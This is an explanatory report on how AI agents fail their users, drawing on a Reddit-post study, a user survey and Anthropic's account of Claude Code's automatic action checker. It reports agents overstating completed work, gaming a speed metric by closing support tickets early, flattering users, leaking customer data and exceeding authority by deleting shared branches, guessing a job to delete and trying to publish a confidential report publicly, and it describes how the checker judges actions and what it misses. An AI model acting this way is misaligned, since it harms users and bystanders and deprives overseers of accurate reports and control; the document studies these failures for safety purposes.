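On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making its automatic checker the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans. Future approval figures will be harder to interpret, because a user who approves nothing by hand may just have kept the default setting.

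### What users complain about

Usage logs seldom show whether an agent did what its user expected. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) looked for users' own accounts in 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They searched for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user didn't expect, including cases of delegation regret. They excluded service outages and problems the agent lacked the ability to solve.

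The researchers first found 15 such posts in each community and used them to draft a list of failure types. They then had a language model search larger samples for types they had missed, which added six for a total of 23. Finally, a model sorted the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. Compared with labels that two researchers assigned by hand to 95 posts, the model's labels were about 95% accurate, but it missed roughly a third of the failures.

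| Group | Share of reported failures | Example from a user |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | 29.0% | An agent stuck in a loop apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times |
| Adherence failure | 26.8% | The user approved a plan and the agent did something else |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | The agent reported updating 15 files but had left one unchanged |
| Autonomy boundary failure | 15.7% | The user asked for advice and the agent rewrote the text itself |
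| Social norm violation | 6.8% | The agent agreed eagerly with all feedback |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | The agent revealed customers' names and the times of their reservations |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | An agent judged on speed closed support requests before customers had confirmed a fix |

Autonomy boundary failures include asking too little and asking too much. Users reported 276 cases in which an agent should have asked before taking an important step, and 81 in which it asked unnecessarily.

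Over the 18 months, adherence failures fell from 31% to 21% of complaints, while termination and resource failures became more common. Mittal and colleagues suggest that as models got better at following instructions, people gave them bigger tasks, on which an agent can waste more time and money.

Only 2.7% of the posts describe a failure, but this is a poor measure of how often agents fail, because many posts don't describe a task and people are more likely to write about a dramatic failure than a dull one. Most of the communities focus on coding or building AI systems, so the collection contains little about shopping or personal email.

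The developers' logs allow a better estimate of how often agents overstate their success. In an analysis cited by Baumann and colleagues, the research organisation Transluce found that agents did this in 1.8% of sessions.

### The failures people don't notice

Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users of agents. They first asked each person to recall a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific delegation failure, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 kinds.

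Each person then read short scenarios about five kinds of failure and said whether they had experienced each one. This time, every kind had happened to at least one person. Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology, 13 said they had experienced it, although nobody had mentioned it unprompted. How often a failure appeared on Reddit was also unrelated to how many people said they had experienced it. People clearly forget a great deal without a scenario to prompt them, although a scenario may also lead them to recognise something that only resembles their own experience.

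Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. The failures they rated more serious tended to be the ones they thought harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 kinds of failure. Bypassing security controls was rated most serious, averaging 4.24 out of 5, followed by exposing information at 4.14. Approval prompts and interruptions are least useful against failures that are hard to notice, because a user has to notice a problem before stepping in.

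This also makes hidden failures look rarer than they are. Only one of 14 people had experienced having information exposed, but an agent can leak someone's data without that person finding out. The ratings of serious failures therefore depend heavily on people who imagined them.

People who had experienced a failure considered it less serious, easier to notice and less of a reason to stop delegating than people who hadn't. They may have learned that such failures are manageable. But the study recruited people who still used agents often, so it would have missed anyone who stopped using them after a severe failure.

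People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest restricting the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one more often changed their instructions or checked the work themselves. One participant now always inspects the code changes instead of trusting the agent's summary of them.

Researchers have often paid the least attention to the failures that users encounter most. For each kind of failure, Mittal and colleagues looked for signs of an active research field, such as influential papers, surveys, benchmarks and workshops. Of the 214 signs they found, only 20 concerned agents acting for a user. Eleven of 17 participants had seen an agent keep running without making progress, yet they found only three papers on preventing this and no agreed name for it. Exposure of information, which one participant in 14 had experienced, has benchmarks, a workshop and a special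 issue of a journal.

Part of this mismatch comes from definitions. Overconfident answers are common and have been studied a great deal, but in models that answer questions without acting for anyone. Rare failures can also be worth studying, since one leak of medical records can do more harm than many wasted hours.

### When an agent exceeds its authority

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several incidents in which an agent turned a reasonable request into a harmful action. The descriptions are adapted from a log the company keeps of its agents' misbehaviour.

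In one case, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a piece of software, and it can be stored on the user's own computer or on a server shared with colleagues. The user had authorised some tidying but may have meant only the branches on their own computer. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked out those that matched a pattern and deleted them.

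Anthropic's main response was the automatic checker, a second model that compares each potentially harmful action with what the user asked for before the action goes ahead. The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a vague request to clean up should not permit a mass deletion.

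Anthropic tested the checker on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, and it let through about nine (17%). In most of the misses the company examined, the checker had identified the danger but interpreted the user's words too broadly. For example, it could treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed change, as permission to overwrite the code's history. Vague instructions can therefore mislead both the checker and the agent in much the same way.

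In another incident, Claude Code failed to upload a report to an internal drive at Anthropic, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The user had only authorised storing the report inside the company. The checker blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. Anthropic has since said that the checker now looks at whether a destination is public before code goes there, and that it is designed never to approve sending confidential data outside, even when the user asks.

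These accounts come from Anthropic, which built the agent, and they support its case for the checker. Anthropic also examined sessions from ordinary use that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker. But users chose their own mode, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also exclude sessions that the safety systems didn't flag.

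In one case from the log, a user told the agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a group of shared computers. The agent searched for jobs, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic notes that the job could have belonged to another person. The checker should now block a deletion when the agent has guessed the target.

A colleague who lost a job this way would have approved nothing, could not have interrupted the agent, and would be missing from most of the evidence. Usage records cover what users do. Mittal and colleagues define a failure by what the user expected, so they would not count a case where an agent harmed a stranger by doing exactly what its user wanted. Their collection includes the leaked restaurant reservations because someone noticed the leak and wrote about it, but the diners may never have found out. To report such harm, the people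 affected would need to know that an agent had caused it, whose agent it was and where to complain.
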